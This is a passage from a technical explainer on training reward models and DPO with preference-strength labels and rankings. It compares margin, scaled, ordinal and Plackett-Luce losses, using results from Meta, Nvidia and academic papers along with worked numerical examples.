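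Contrary labels stop the gap from widening, as they do in the ordinary loss, but weighting the labels can also change which response wins. If four in ten annotators find A much better and six in ten find B slightly better, the ordinary loss puts B ahead by 0.41. The scaled loss puts A ahead by 0.69, because the four votes for A each have a weight of 3 and the six for B each have a weight of 1. Whether that is desirable depends on whether annotators mean the same thing by "much better".

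### Margins in Llama 2 and Llama 3

For Llama 2, Meta collected more than a million comparisons and asked annotators to mark each choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". It tried two sets of margins on its helpfulness reward model, a small set (1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0) and a large set (3, 2, 1 and 0). The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs that each version ordered correctly.

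| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Margins gave a small gain in accuracy, about half a point overall and 1.3 to 1.6 points on the most distinct pairs, which Meta considered the most important for improving the chat model. The large margins slightly lowered accuracy on the closest pairs.

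Meta found that margins also pushed reward scores towards two extremes, high and low, and that larger margins made the split sharper. This is awkward for a method that uses graded labels, because it leaves less room on the scale for responses of middling quality. Meta noted that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift in the reward distribution and recommended more work on calibrating the scores.

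Meta removed the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the reason as "diminishing improvements after data scaling", meaning that the margin helped less as the dataset grew. One plausible explanation is that a large dataset already contains much of the same information, in the conflicting winners of similar pairs. Another is that the labels became less varied. During the Llama 2 project, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" labels rose sharply as the models improved, because annotators were increasingly choosing between two good responses. Those pairs have a margin of zero, so their loss is the same as it would be without a margin. For Llama 3, Meta discarded close pairs, so a margin would mostly have separated "significantly better" from "better".

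Other developers have not settled on a replacement. Lambert writes that using the magnitude of a preference has improved training in some cases but "has not converged as a standard practice".

### The HelpSteer2-Preference comparison

Wang and colleagues compared the ordinary, margin and scaled losses on the same data. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,766 pairs, each with a preference strength of 1, 2 or 3 after averaging several annotators' ratings. They left out the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, so the comparison includes no ties. Some reward models started from the ordinary language model, and others from a reward model that the team had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4. The scores are averages over the four categories of RewardBench.

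| Starting point | Ordinary | Margin | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Model trained on ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss scored highest both times, by 1.2 and 0.7 points. The model trained on ratings scored 93.0 before any training on pairs, so only the scaled loss improved on its starting point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters less than using all the information in the annotations, including preference strength.

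The evidence for the scaled loss is weaker than it looks from the table. For each method, the team tried three learning rates, saved several versions of the model during training and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. Choosing versions by their test scores inflates all the results and makes differences of about a point hard to interpret. The advantage was also uneven. Among models that started from the language model, the scaled loss beat the margin loss mainly on difficult chat prompts (83.5 against 78.5), and the ordinary loss scored best on reasoning (97.9, against 96.0 for the scaled loss and 94.8 for the margin loss).

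Wang and colleagues suggest that weights also help by reducing the influence of the error-prone labels on close pairs. Any rule that favours distinct pairs does the same, including Meta's practice of discarding close ones.

The same team built all three ideas into DPO by replacing the reward gap with the implicit reward gap. They tested the resulting models on Arena Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Arena Hard has 500 difficult prompts, and a judge model compares each answer with a fixed model's answer. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 simpler prompts and adjusts for answer length.

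| Training | Arena Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.7 | 38.1 |
| Ordinary DPO | 52.8 | 40.4 |
| Margin DPO | 52.6 | 41.1 |
| Scaled DPO | 52.9 | 41.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with the best reward model | 85.0 | 57.6 |

The three DPO versions are indistinguishable on Arena Hard. Their scores differ by 0.3 points, with a margin of error of nearly 3, and all are below the starting model's. Reinforcement learning with the REINFORCE algorithm made a far larger difference than changing how DPO handled preference strength.

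Nvidia nevertheless kept the scaled loss. In 2025, Wang and colleagues used it to train their conventional reward models for HelpSteer3-Preference, citing the earlier comparison. In the same paper, they call RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the strongest reward models, because the best ones already scored above 95% on it and models could exploit format differences between some of its correct and incorrect answers. The case for the scaled loss therefore depends largely on results from a benchmark that Nvidia has since abandoned.

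### Learning the levels from the data

Margins, weights and soft labels require developers to choose numbers by hand. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that developers have no principled way to decide whether "much better" should count twice or three times as much as "slightly better", and that they must retune the numbers whenever the scale changes. They propose learning the numbers with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories such as star ratings.

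The method extends the Rao-Kupper model of ties by adding more thresholds, which divide the perceived reward gap into levels. Nvidia's scale from −3 to 3 has seven levels once it includes the averages that round to zero, so it needs six thresholds, three below zero and three above. From here d is the first response's reward minus the second's, whichever wins. The probability of a label is

P(label) = σ(upper − d) − σ(lower − d),

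where "upper" and "lower" are the thresholds on either side of that level. The highest level has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1, and the lowest level has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0. With only three levels (win, tie and loss) and thresholds at α and −α, this is exactly the Rao-Kupper model.

Afsharrad and colleagues derive two losses. The first is the negative logarithm of this probability. For each of the six thresholds, the second, called the all-threshold loss, adds −log σ(d − threshold) if the label implies that the gap d should be above the threshold, and −log σ(threshold − d) if it should be below. This second loss is not based on a model of how people produce labels.

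Take thresholds of 0.5, 2 and 4, with matching negative ones, and a gap of 1 between A and B:

| Label | Range of the perceived gap | Probability | Likelihood loss | All-threshold loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A much better | above 4 | 0.047 | 3.05 | 5.09 |
| A better | 2 to 4 | 0.222 | 1.51 | 2.09 |
| A slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 0.354 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 | 1.63 | 1.59 |
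| B slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | 0.135 | 2.00 | 3.09 |
| B better | −4 to −2 | 0.041 | 3.20 | 6.09 |
| B much better | below −4 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 11.09 |

In the all-threshold loss, every threshold on the wrong side adds exactly the distance by which the gap misses it. Changing the label from "slightly better" to "better" adds 1, because the gap of 1 falls short of the threshold at 2 by that amount. Changing it again to "much better" adds 3, the distance to the threshold at 4. (For labels that favour the first response, the formula in the paper puts one threshold on the wrong side, which would give "slightly better" the same target as a tie. The version here matches the likelihood. If the code contains the same slip, it may have held back the all-threshold results.)

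The likelihood loss gives most labels a finite target for the reward gap. The loss for "slightly better" is lowest at a gap of 1.25, the midpoint of the range from 0.5 to 2, and the loss for "better" is lowest at 3. Training on a pair with a gap of 5 and the label "slightly better" would pull the two rewards closer together, which neither a margin nor a weight can do. The exception is the highest level, "much better". Its loss is −log σ(d − 4), which is Llama 2's margin loss with a learned margin, so it still pushes the gap wider without limit.

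### Why the thresholds need a penalty

Unless their scale is constrained, the thresholds and rewards can grow together. In the example, the label "slightly better" has a probability of 0.354. Multiplying every reward and threshold by 10 gives a gap of 10 between thresholds of 5 and 20, and the probability rises to 0.993. The loss falls from 1.04 to 0.007, although the labels and predicted levels are unchanged. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if a model places every training pair in its correct level, the loss approaches zero as the scale grows, so no finite solution is best.

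They prevent this by adding a penalty equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. The penalty applies only to the thresholds, but it also limits the rewards, because a reward gap that outgrew the thresholds would land in the wrong level. In their training runs, the thresholds kept growing without the penalty. With λ at 1 they settled quickly, and with λ at 0.1 they moved in sudden steps before settling. The reward model was unreliable during those steps, so the researchers excluded versions saved then.

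They also tested a symmetric version, in which each negative threshold mirrors a positive one, against an asymmetric version that learns all six separately. They justify the asymmetric version by suggesting that people may endorse a response more cautiously than they criticize one. That reasoning doesn't quite fit pairs, because calling A much better than B both endorses A and criticizes B. Asymmetric thresholds can, however, capture an effect of the order in which annotators see the responses. Wang and colleagues found a small order effect in the 2024 Nvidia data, where annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, though. A reward model should not reproduce an order effect, so symmetric thresholds are the better default.

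### Results with learned thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on each of Nvidia's two datasets. They tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, a harder test whose incorrect responses can differ from correct ones by a single word. This gives twelve settings. The symmetric likelihood loss had the best overall score in seven of them, the scaled loss in two, and the margin, soft-label and all-threshold losses in one each. Averaging each method's scores over the models and datasets gives the following percentages:

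| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Likelihood, symmetric thresholds | 78.5 | 63.8 |
| Likelihood, asymmetric thresholds | 75.1 | 60.1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 |

The symmetric version has the best averages, but it leads the best older method by only 1 to 2 points, and each result comes from a single random seed. Its ranking also varied widely. On the 2024 data, it beat every older loss on RewardBench by at least 4 points with Llama but trailed the soft-label loss by 4 with Zephyr. These comparisons show which use of preference strength worked best, but they leave out the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't show whether using strength helped at all.

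In a separate comparison on RewardBench, an ordinary reward model ranked the wrong response first 433 times and the symmetric ordinal model did so 282 times, or 35% fewer. The average size of these mistakes, measured by how much more reward the wrong response received, fell much further, from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, with the remaining mistakes confined to ambiguous pairs.

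The drop in the size of mistakes may partly reflect a smaller reward scale. Dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would cut its average mistake by 90% without changing any rankings. The threshold penalty has a similar effect. On evaluation data, the regularized models gave chosen responses rewards of about 0 to 2 and rejected ones about −1 to −2, while the ordinary model made mistakes as large as 20. A fairer measure would divide the size of each model's mistakes by the typical size of its correct gaps. The fall in the number of mistakes is the stronger result because it does not depend on scale.

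The ordinal model can also predict the strength label. On 448 held-out pairs from the 2024 data, it predicted the exact level for 29.7%, came within one level for 72.5% and within two levels for 92.9%. It predicted the exact level for 60.2% of its training pairs, so much of what it learned did not carry over to new responses. For comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues froze models trained with the three older losses and fitted thresholds to their reward gaps.

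| Method | Exact level | Within one level |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds added later | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| Soft label, thresholds added later | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| Margin, thresholds added later | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Symmetric ordinal model | 29.7% | 72.5% |

The three older losses are weak baselines. About 22% of the pairs in the dataset are labeled zero overall, and another 33% are labeled "slightly better" in one direction or the other. If the held-out pairs are similar, always answering "equal" would be exactly right 22% of the time and within one level 55% of the time, which is better than all three losses. A likely reason they did poorly is that the researchers fitted the thresholds to gaps on the training pairs, which the models had partly memorized. With the margin loss, accuracy within one level was 77.8% on those pairs and 48.7% on new ones. Fitting the thresholds on separate data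 would have been a better test of whether they must be learned together with the rewards. The ordinal model beats always answering "equal" by about 8 points on exact levels and 17 within one level.

### Tests with corrupted labels

Afsharrad and colleagues tested how label errors affect the symmetric model by corrupting between a quarter and all of the training labels in the 2024 data. In one test they moved each affected label up or down one level at random, and in the other they replaced it with a random level. The table gives RewardBench averages for the Llama model, which scored 84.3 with clean labels.

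| Share of labels corrupted | Moved one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8 | 80.4 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 75.7 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.2 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 53.2 |

Moving labels by one level did little harm, even when it affected every label. The researchers credit the thresholds with absorbing the errors, but the test is mild. A one-level move can turn "slightly better" into "equal" or "better", but it cannot reverse a stated preference. The moves also go up and down equally often, so they partly cancel out across similar pairs. The test does not simulate consistent errors, such as those of an annotator who always exaggerates.

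Random replacement is harsher, because three of the seven levels favour the opposite response. Even so, when half the labels are replaced this way, about 71% of the pairs with a clear winner still point in the right direction, only about 21% point in the wrong one, and the rest are marked equal. A score of 75.7 is respectable under those conditions. But the researchers tested no other loss in either way, so the results can't show that ordinal regression is more robust than the alternatives. The ordinary loss uses only the direction of a preference, so it might perform just as well under one-level moves.

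The scores from training with moved labels also roughly show how much results vary by chance. They range from 80.8 to 84.6 and are highest when every label is wrong. If two training runs can differ by almost 4 points for no meaningful reason, most of the differences between losses in the twelve settings could also be due to chance.

### Estimating strength when nobody has labelled it

Many datasets record only which response was preferred, but a developer can still use a margin by estimating the strength of each preference with a reward model. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) describes averaging the reward gap for each pair across several reward models, then using that average as a margin when training a new one. With the ordinary loss on the strongest tenth of the pairs, training loss fell quickly while validation loss rose, a sign of overfitting. Soft labels slowed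 the overfitting, and combining them with margins worked particularly well on those pairs. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) proposes a simpler method, which sets the margin during training to the average of the model's own reward gaps within each batch.

DPO can use estimated margins too. In offset DPO, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed in 2024, the loss becomes −log σ(d − Δ), where d is the implicit reward gap and Δ grows with the difference between the two responses' reward-model scores. In the simplest case, Δ is the score difference, so scores of 7 and 4 give an offset of 3. The offset acts like Llama 2's margin but can take any value instead of one of four. *LRHP* (2024) describes training a separate model on human-labelled examples to predict each pair's margin. Using these predictions in DPO raised a 7-billion-parameter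 Mistral model's Arena Hard score by 6.5 points over standard DPO.

All of these estimates depend on the accuracy of the model that produces them, and a reward model trained on ordinary pairs is a better measure of how often people prefer a response than of how strongly they prefer it.

### Asking which preference is stronger

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) show an annotator two preference pairs, which may come from different prompts, and ask which preference is stronger. The annotator might judge that A's advantage over the muddled explanation C is larger than one recipe's advantage over another. The method uses these comparisons instead of numerical scores because people often compare things more consistently than they rate them.

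The current reward gap of the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one. If the implicit gap between the recipes is 1 and the gap between A and C is 1.5, the loss is −log σ(1.5 − 1), or 0.47, and training widens the gap between A and C. Training treats the weaker pair's gap as a fixed number, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by shrinking that gap or even reversing the weaker preference. The researchers also keep the margin between zero and a chosen maximum and calculate it from a slowly updated copy of the model, because unlimited margins made training unstable.

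Each comparison therefore trains the model only on the stronger pair, so the choice of comparisons matters. In the random version, the researchers match pairs at random. A pair with a strong preference is the stronger one in most of its comparisons, so the model trains on it often and never trains on the weakest pair. This resembles the scaled loss with a margin added. In the iterative version, the researchers find two weaker partners for every pair, so that strong and weak preferences appear equally often.

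They first tested both versions on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored by language models, and used the score differences to decide which preference was stronger. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the implicit rewards order correctly. The win rate is the share of prompts on which a larger reward model preferred the response over one from ordinary DPO.

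| Training | Accuracy | Win rate | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 71.2% | n/a | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin from scores | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Scaled by scores | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Iterative comparisons | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Random comparisons | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

The iterative version ordered the most pairs correctly, but the random version's responses had the higher win rate. The iterative version gained 8 points of accuracy, mostly by ordering weak preferences correctly at the expense of strong ones. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it overfits to weak and noisy preferences. When they replaced the strength comparisons with uninformative labels, its accuracy rose slightly, so the gain seems to come from how often it trains on weak pairs and not from information about which preference is stronger. The random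 version got worse under the same test, so it appears to use the strength information.

Although the scaled loss was the best of the three for Nvidia's reward models, here it produced clearly weaker responses than a margin from the same scores. The tasks and datasets differ too much to say why, but a developer can't assume that the best loss for a reward model is also the best for DPO.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to compare preferences directly, using 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The random version again had the best win rate, 62.2% against 56.9% for the margin from scores. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2, 11.1% against 10.4%, was well within the margin of error. The scaled loss did slightly better than the random version at ordering pairs, with 64.0% against 63.0%.

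GPT-4.1's judgments matched the order implied by the UltraFeedback scores in 75.4% of comparisons, excluding the 7.9% it labeled ties. Neither experiment had people compare preferences. People may find it harder to compare the gap in quality between two explanations with the gap between two recipes than to choose "slightly better" or "much better", but Chittepu and colleagues did not test this.

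## The Plackett-Luce model of a whole ranking

A strength label adds detail to a comparison of two responses, while a ranking covers more responses. It can place response B between A and C without anyone having to judge how far apart they are. Some losses use the ranks without assigning a probability to each order, but the Plackett-Luce model assigns one by treating a ranking as a series of choices.

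### Ranking as repeated choice

In 1959, R. Duncan Luce proposed that a person choosing one item from a set picks each item with a probability proportional to its strength. For two items, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Robin Plackett applied the same rule to whole rankings in 1975. In his model, a judge picks the best item from the full set, then the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. The probability of the ranking is the product of the probabilities of these choices.

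For the three explanations of why the sky is blue, the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 correspond to strengths of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. This gives

P(A, then B, then C) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) × 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486.

| Order | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 |

The three orders that put A above B have a total probability of 0.731, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and the probabilities for the other two pairs match that model too. A comes first in 67% of rankings and C comes last in 70%, but B, the middle response, comes second in only 51%, because it can swap places with either A or C.

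Economists and market researchers use the same model under other names, including "rank-ordered logit" and "exploded logit" (both listed in the manual for *cmrologit*, the Stata command that fits it). Allison and Christakis (1994), in *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items*, point out that the same formula follows if the judge, instead of choosing in sequence, perceives each response's reward once, with an independent random error, and then ranks the responses by perceived reward. The errors must follow an extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve.

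Because of that lopsidedness, ranking from the best down and ranking from the worst up are different models. If responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, the order A, B, C has probability 0.426 when the judge picks the best response first and 0.409 when the judge removes the worst first. With evenly spaced rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the two probabilities happen to be equal.

The model doesn't allow ties, but Allison and Christakis extend it by adding up the probabilities of all the orders consistent with a tie. If an annotator puts A first and leaves B and C tied, the ranking's probability is 0.486 + 0.179 = 0.665, which is the probability that A comes first. This treats a tie as an order that the annotator didn't reveal. A ranking in which every response ties therefore has a probability of 1 and no effect on training, whereas the tie models of Rao and Kupper and of Davidson would move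 the rewards closer together.

Rafailov and colleagues give a DPO version in an appendix. Writing h(y) for the implicit reward of a response, the loss for the ranking A, B, C is

loss = −log [e^h(A) / (e^h(A) + e^h(B) + e^h(C))] − log [e^h(B) / (e^h(B) + e^h(C))].

The term that depends only on the prompt cancels here too, because it multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by the same factor. With two responses, the formula reduces to ordinary DPO.

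### The push on the middle response

Each choice in the series raises the winner's reward and lowers the rewards of the responses it beat. The upward push on the winner is one minus its probability of winning, and the downward push on each loser is that loser's probability of winning. B loses the first choice and wins the second, so at rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the first pushes it down by 0.245 and the second pushes it up by 0.269, for a net upward push of 0.024.

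The next table compares this with two ways of reducing the ranking to pairs. Positive numbers raise the reward.

| Loss | Current rewards | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C only | 0, 0, 0 | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| All three pairs, summed | 0, 0, 0 | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Plackett-Luce | 0, 0, 0 | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |
| A over C only | 2, 1, 0 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |
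| All three pairs, summed | 2, 1, 0 | +0.39 | 0 | −0.39 |
| Plackett-Luce | 2, 1, 0 | +0.33 | +0.02 | −0.36 |

The zeros for B have different causes. If the developer keeps only A over C, the loss doesn't include B. If the developer keeps all three pairs, the loss to A pushes B's score down exactly as hard as the win over C pushes it up, but only while B's score is halfway between the other two. If the model wrongly scored B at −5, with A at 2 and C at 0, both the pairwise sum and Plackett-Luce would push B's score up by 0.99. If the model scored B at 4, the pairwise sum would push it down by 0.86 and Plackett-Luce by 0.85.

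The first rows apply at the start of DPO training, when every implicit reward is zero. Plackett-Luce then raises the middle response, B, by 1/6, because B had a 1/3 chance of winning the first choice and a 1/2 chance of winning the second. In a ranking of four, it raises the second response by 0.42 and lowers the third by only 0.08, while the pairwise sum raises the second and lowers the third by 0.5 each. At this stage, Plackett-Luce is therefore slightly more favourable to middle responses overall and concentrates more of the downward push on the last one.

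The advantage doesn't last. If every ranking has the order A, B, C, training with either loss widens the gaps between rewards indefinitely and keeps B about halfway between A and C, even if B is really almost as good as A. As with pairs, only disagreement between labels can show how close B is to A. With true rewards of 2, 1.9 and 0, A would come first in 49% of rankings and B in 44%, and a model fitted to those proportions would place B close to A.

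### Splitting a ranking into pairs

OpenAI used the pairwise sum for InstructGPT, keeping every pair that its annotators' rankings implied. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the team asked for rankings because this let them collect comparisons faster.

When the team shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs and could contribute to eight updates. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch, which improved accuracy and log loss on validation data. This also saved computation, because the reward model processed each response once instead of once per pair. The loss is averaged over the prompt's pairs, and Lambert notes that without this reweighting, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the total.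 A ranking of nine would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses are not independent, because once an annotator has put A above B and B above C, the order of A and C follows. Under the Plackett-Luce model, if all nine responses are equally good, the ranking contains about as much information on their rewards as 12 comparisons of randomly chosen pairs by separate annotators. A ranking of four is equivalent to 3.8 such comparisons, and a ranking of three to 2.3.

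The pairwise loss treats the pairs as independent anyway. Multiplying the three pair probabilities for A, B and C gives 0.47 instead of 0.486. It also assigns a total probability of 13% to the two cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse), which no ranking can contain.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compare fitting the full ranking likelihood with splitting each ranking into pairs. They assume that annotators rank exactly as the Plackett-Luce model describes and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the prompt and response, which is like training only the last layer of a reward model. They prove that both methods converge on the true weights as the data grow, so splitting a ranking into pairs introduces no systematic error. The full likelihood is more efficient, meaning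 that with enough data its estimates vary less from one dataset to another.

Their simulations used rankings of four and nine items with three features each, and between 10 and 500 rankings. The full likelihood had the smaller error as the data grew, and the difference was larger for rankings of nine items. Their error bound for limited data is worse for the full likelihood because the bound grows steeply with the number of items, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

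The gain is modest for the list lengths developers use. Zhu and colleagues' variance formulas imply that when all the responses are equally good, the pairwise method needs about 4% more rankings than the full likelihood to reach the same precision with three responses per ranking, 6% more with four, and 14% more with nine. When three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, it needs 1% to 9% more, depending on which reward gap the developer wants to estimate. The choice between these two losses matters less than keeping the middle response.

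Longer lists may also be harder to rank well. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to short lists because people struggle to compare many items. They cite a recommended maximum of seven, whereas InstructGPT's annotators sometimes ranked nine responses.

### Near-copies and irrelevant alternatives

The efficiency result depends on the Plackett-Luce model being true. The model assumes independence from irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is in the set. The standard counterexample is a set that contains near-copies of the same response.

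Suppose 73% of annotators prefer the clear explanation A to the vague B, and the rest prefer B because it is shorter. If we add a copy of A with one word changed, the annotators who prefer B should still rank it first, so B should still come first 27% of the time. The Plackett-Luce model keeps the odds between A and B fixed and gives the copy the same strength as A, which lowers B's chance of coming first to 16%.

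The model is wrong here because it assumes that errors are independent, so that an annotator who undervalues A is no more likely to undervalue the copy, even though both have the same length, structure and analogy. A developer can easily produce sets like this by sampling several responses from one language model.

Fitting the full likelihood to such rankings also distorts the rewards. If annotators order the two copies at random, the best-fitting gap between A and B is 1.33 instead of 1, which corresponds to 79% of annotators preferring A. The sum of pairwise losses still gives a gap of 1, because it fits the share of annotators who prefer A in each pair. The full likelihood would save a few per cent of the data, but its error here outweighs that saving.

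Allison and Christakis accept the assumption as an approximation. They argue that relaxing it usually creates difficult computation or identification problems, and that the assumption is no less plausible for rankings than for single choices. Violations are easier to detect in rankings because each ranking contains several choices.

### Whether lower ranks are less reliable

The model also assumes that judges make every choice in the series with the same amount of noise. But an annotator may take care in choosing the best response and then rank the rest carelessly, or may find it harder to compare two poor explanations than two good ones.

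Economists have tested this by fitting the model to the top choices alone and then adding one lower rank at a time. If the model is correct, the estimates should become more precise but otherwise stay about the same. Several studies, beginning with Chapman and Staelin in 1982, found that the estimates changed significantly. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, observed that the estimates often shrank towards zero with each added rank, as if people were less certain about the options they liked less.

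To allow for this, Hausman and Ruud gave each stage its own scale, a number that multiplies all the rewards. A scale of 0.7 at the second choice would reduce the probability of B over C from 0.731 to 0.668. Allison and Christakis instead suggest dropping the lower ranks when rankings become less reliable toward the bottom.

Dropping the lower ranks would be a poor choice for a developer interested in the middle response. In a ranking of three, B wins only the second choice. If the loss uses only the first choice, B counts only as a loser, and at rewards of 2, 1 and 0 the loss pushes B's reward down by 0.245 and C's by 0.09. B's reward could recover only through other rankings in which B or a similar response came first.

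Lower ranks are not always noisier. Allison and Christakis analysed 413 physicians' rankings of eight forms of life support, ordered by how willing the physicians were to withdraw them. Estimates from the first four ranks differed clearly from those for the later ranks. If the later answers were more random, the estimated differences between treatments should be closer to zero, but their spread was almost the same, 0.81 for early ranks and 0.77 for late ones. Allison and Christakis add that early and late estimates can also differ simply because individuals have different preferences, and that three-way rankings can in some cases help to identify groups with different preferences.

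Estimates can also shrink because the statistical model assumes the wrong distribution of errors. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, simulated judges who ranked items perfectly consistently, by sorting their perceived values, but whose errors did not follow the extreme-value distribution that the model assumes. In one example, the true values of three items were 2.22, 1.11 and 0, close to the rewards of A, B and C. The table gives the model's estimates for the first two items with unlimited data and the third fixed at zero.

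| Distribution of errors | From top choices only | From full rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-value, as the model assumes | 2.22 and 1.11 | 2.22 and 1.11 |
| Normal | 2.33 and 1.30 | 1.97 and 0.95 |
| Uniform | 2.21 and 1.27 | 1.85 and 0.88 |

With normal errors, adding the second choice lowers both estimates, as carelessness would. A standard test for inconsistent ranking, designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time, gave one in 20% of samples of 100 judges and 78% of samples of 500. In a simulation with five items and normal errors, the estimated scale fell to 0.82 at the second choice, 0.71 at the third and 0.63 at the fourth, although no judge was less careful at the lower ranks.

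Uniform shrinkage matters little for a reward model, as with evenly split ties, but misplacing a middle response matters more. The second item's true value is half the first's. With normal errors, fitting the full rankings gives an estimate of 48% of the first item's value, while fitting only the top choices gives 56%. Including the lower ranks distorts the overall scale but makes the middle item's relative position more accurate.

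These studies concern consumer products, medical treatments and simulated judges. Comparing several long responses takes much more reading, so annotators may well become careless sooner. InstructGPT's training annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but that figure pools all comparisons, so it doesn't show whether they ordered the best responses more reliably than the worst.

### Training against errors in the ranking

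Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the full ranking but change the loss to allow for mistakes in it. They assume that the recorded ranking could be wrong with a probability of up to ρ, a number the developer chooses, and that any error takes the most damaging form possible. The loss becomes

(1 − ρ) × Plackett-Luce loss of the recorded ranking + ρ × Plackett-Luce loss of the worst ranking.

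Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking is always the reverse of the model's current ranking. A single sort therefore finds it, without the need to check every possible order (there are 362,880 for nine responses). If A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the recorded order A, B, C has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse has a loss of 3.72. With ρ at 0.05, the combined loss is 0.87.

The correction penalizes confidence. When there are only two responses and the model orders them as the annotator did, the corrected loss equals the soft-label loss with a target of 1 − ρ. Setting ρ to 0.05 gives a target of 0.95, which stops the gap from growing past 2.94. If the model orders them the other way, the recorded label is already the worst case, so the correction has no effect.

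Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses per prompt, by corrupting the training rankings in two ways. Near-tie corruption swaps the two neighbours with the closest scores. Top-rank corruption moves a lower response to first place. They measured success with Kendall's τ on uncorrupted test rankings, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, 0 when they agree on half the pairs and −1 when one reverses the other. These are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters:

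| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Near ties swapped in 40% | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| Near ties swapped in all | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Wrong top response in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Wrong top response in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

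With ρ at 0.05, the correction slightly reduced performance on clean rankings and improved it in all four corrupted conditions, and the same was true of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Most of the improvements were below 0.01, and the only large ones came when every ranking had the wrong response at the top. With ρ at 0.10, the method did worse than plain Plackett-Luce in seven of the eight corrupted conditions across the two models. This is a weakness, because more protection should help most when the labels are worst. A developer who doesn't know how noisy the rankings are would need clean data to choose ρ.

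The results for plain Plackett-Luce are more informative about middle responses. On clean rankings, it beat DPO by 0.046 in Kendall's τ with the larger model, or about 2 more pairs in 100 ordered correctly, but trailed by 0.010 with the smaller one. When every ranking had the wrong response at the top, it beat DPO with both models, probably because the order of the other responses was still mostly right. But the DPO baseline was trained on chosen-rejected pairs, and Kendall's τ also measures the order of the middle responses, which Plackett-Luce trains on directly. A baseline that used all six pairs from each ranking would have shown how much of the advantage came from the likelihood and how much from keeping the middle responses.

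Swapping near ties did far less harm than promoting the wrong response to first place. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the loss, in which an error at the top corrupts the choice from the full list. Promotion is also a larger error, since moving the last response to first place reverses three of the six pairs, while a swap reverses only the pair closest in quality.

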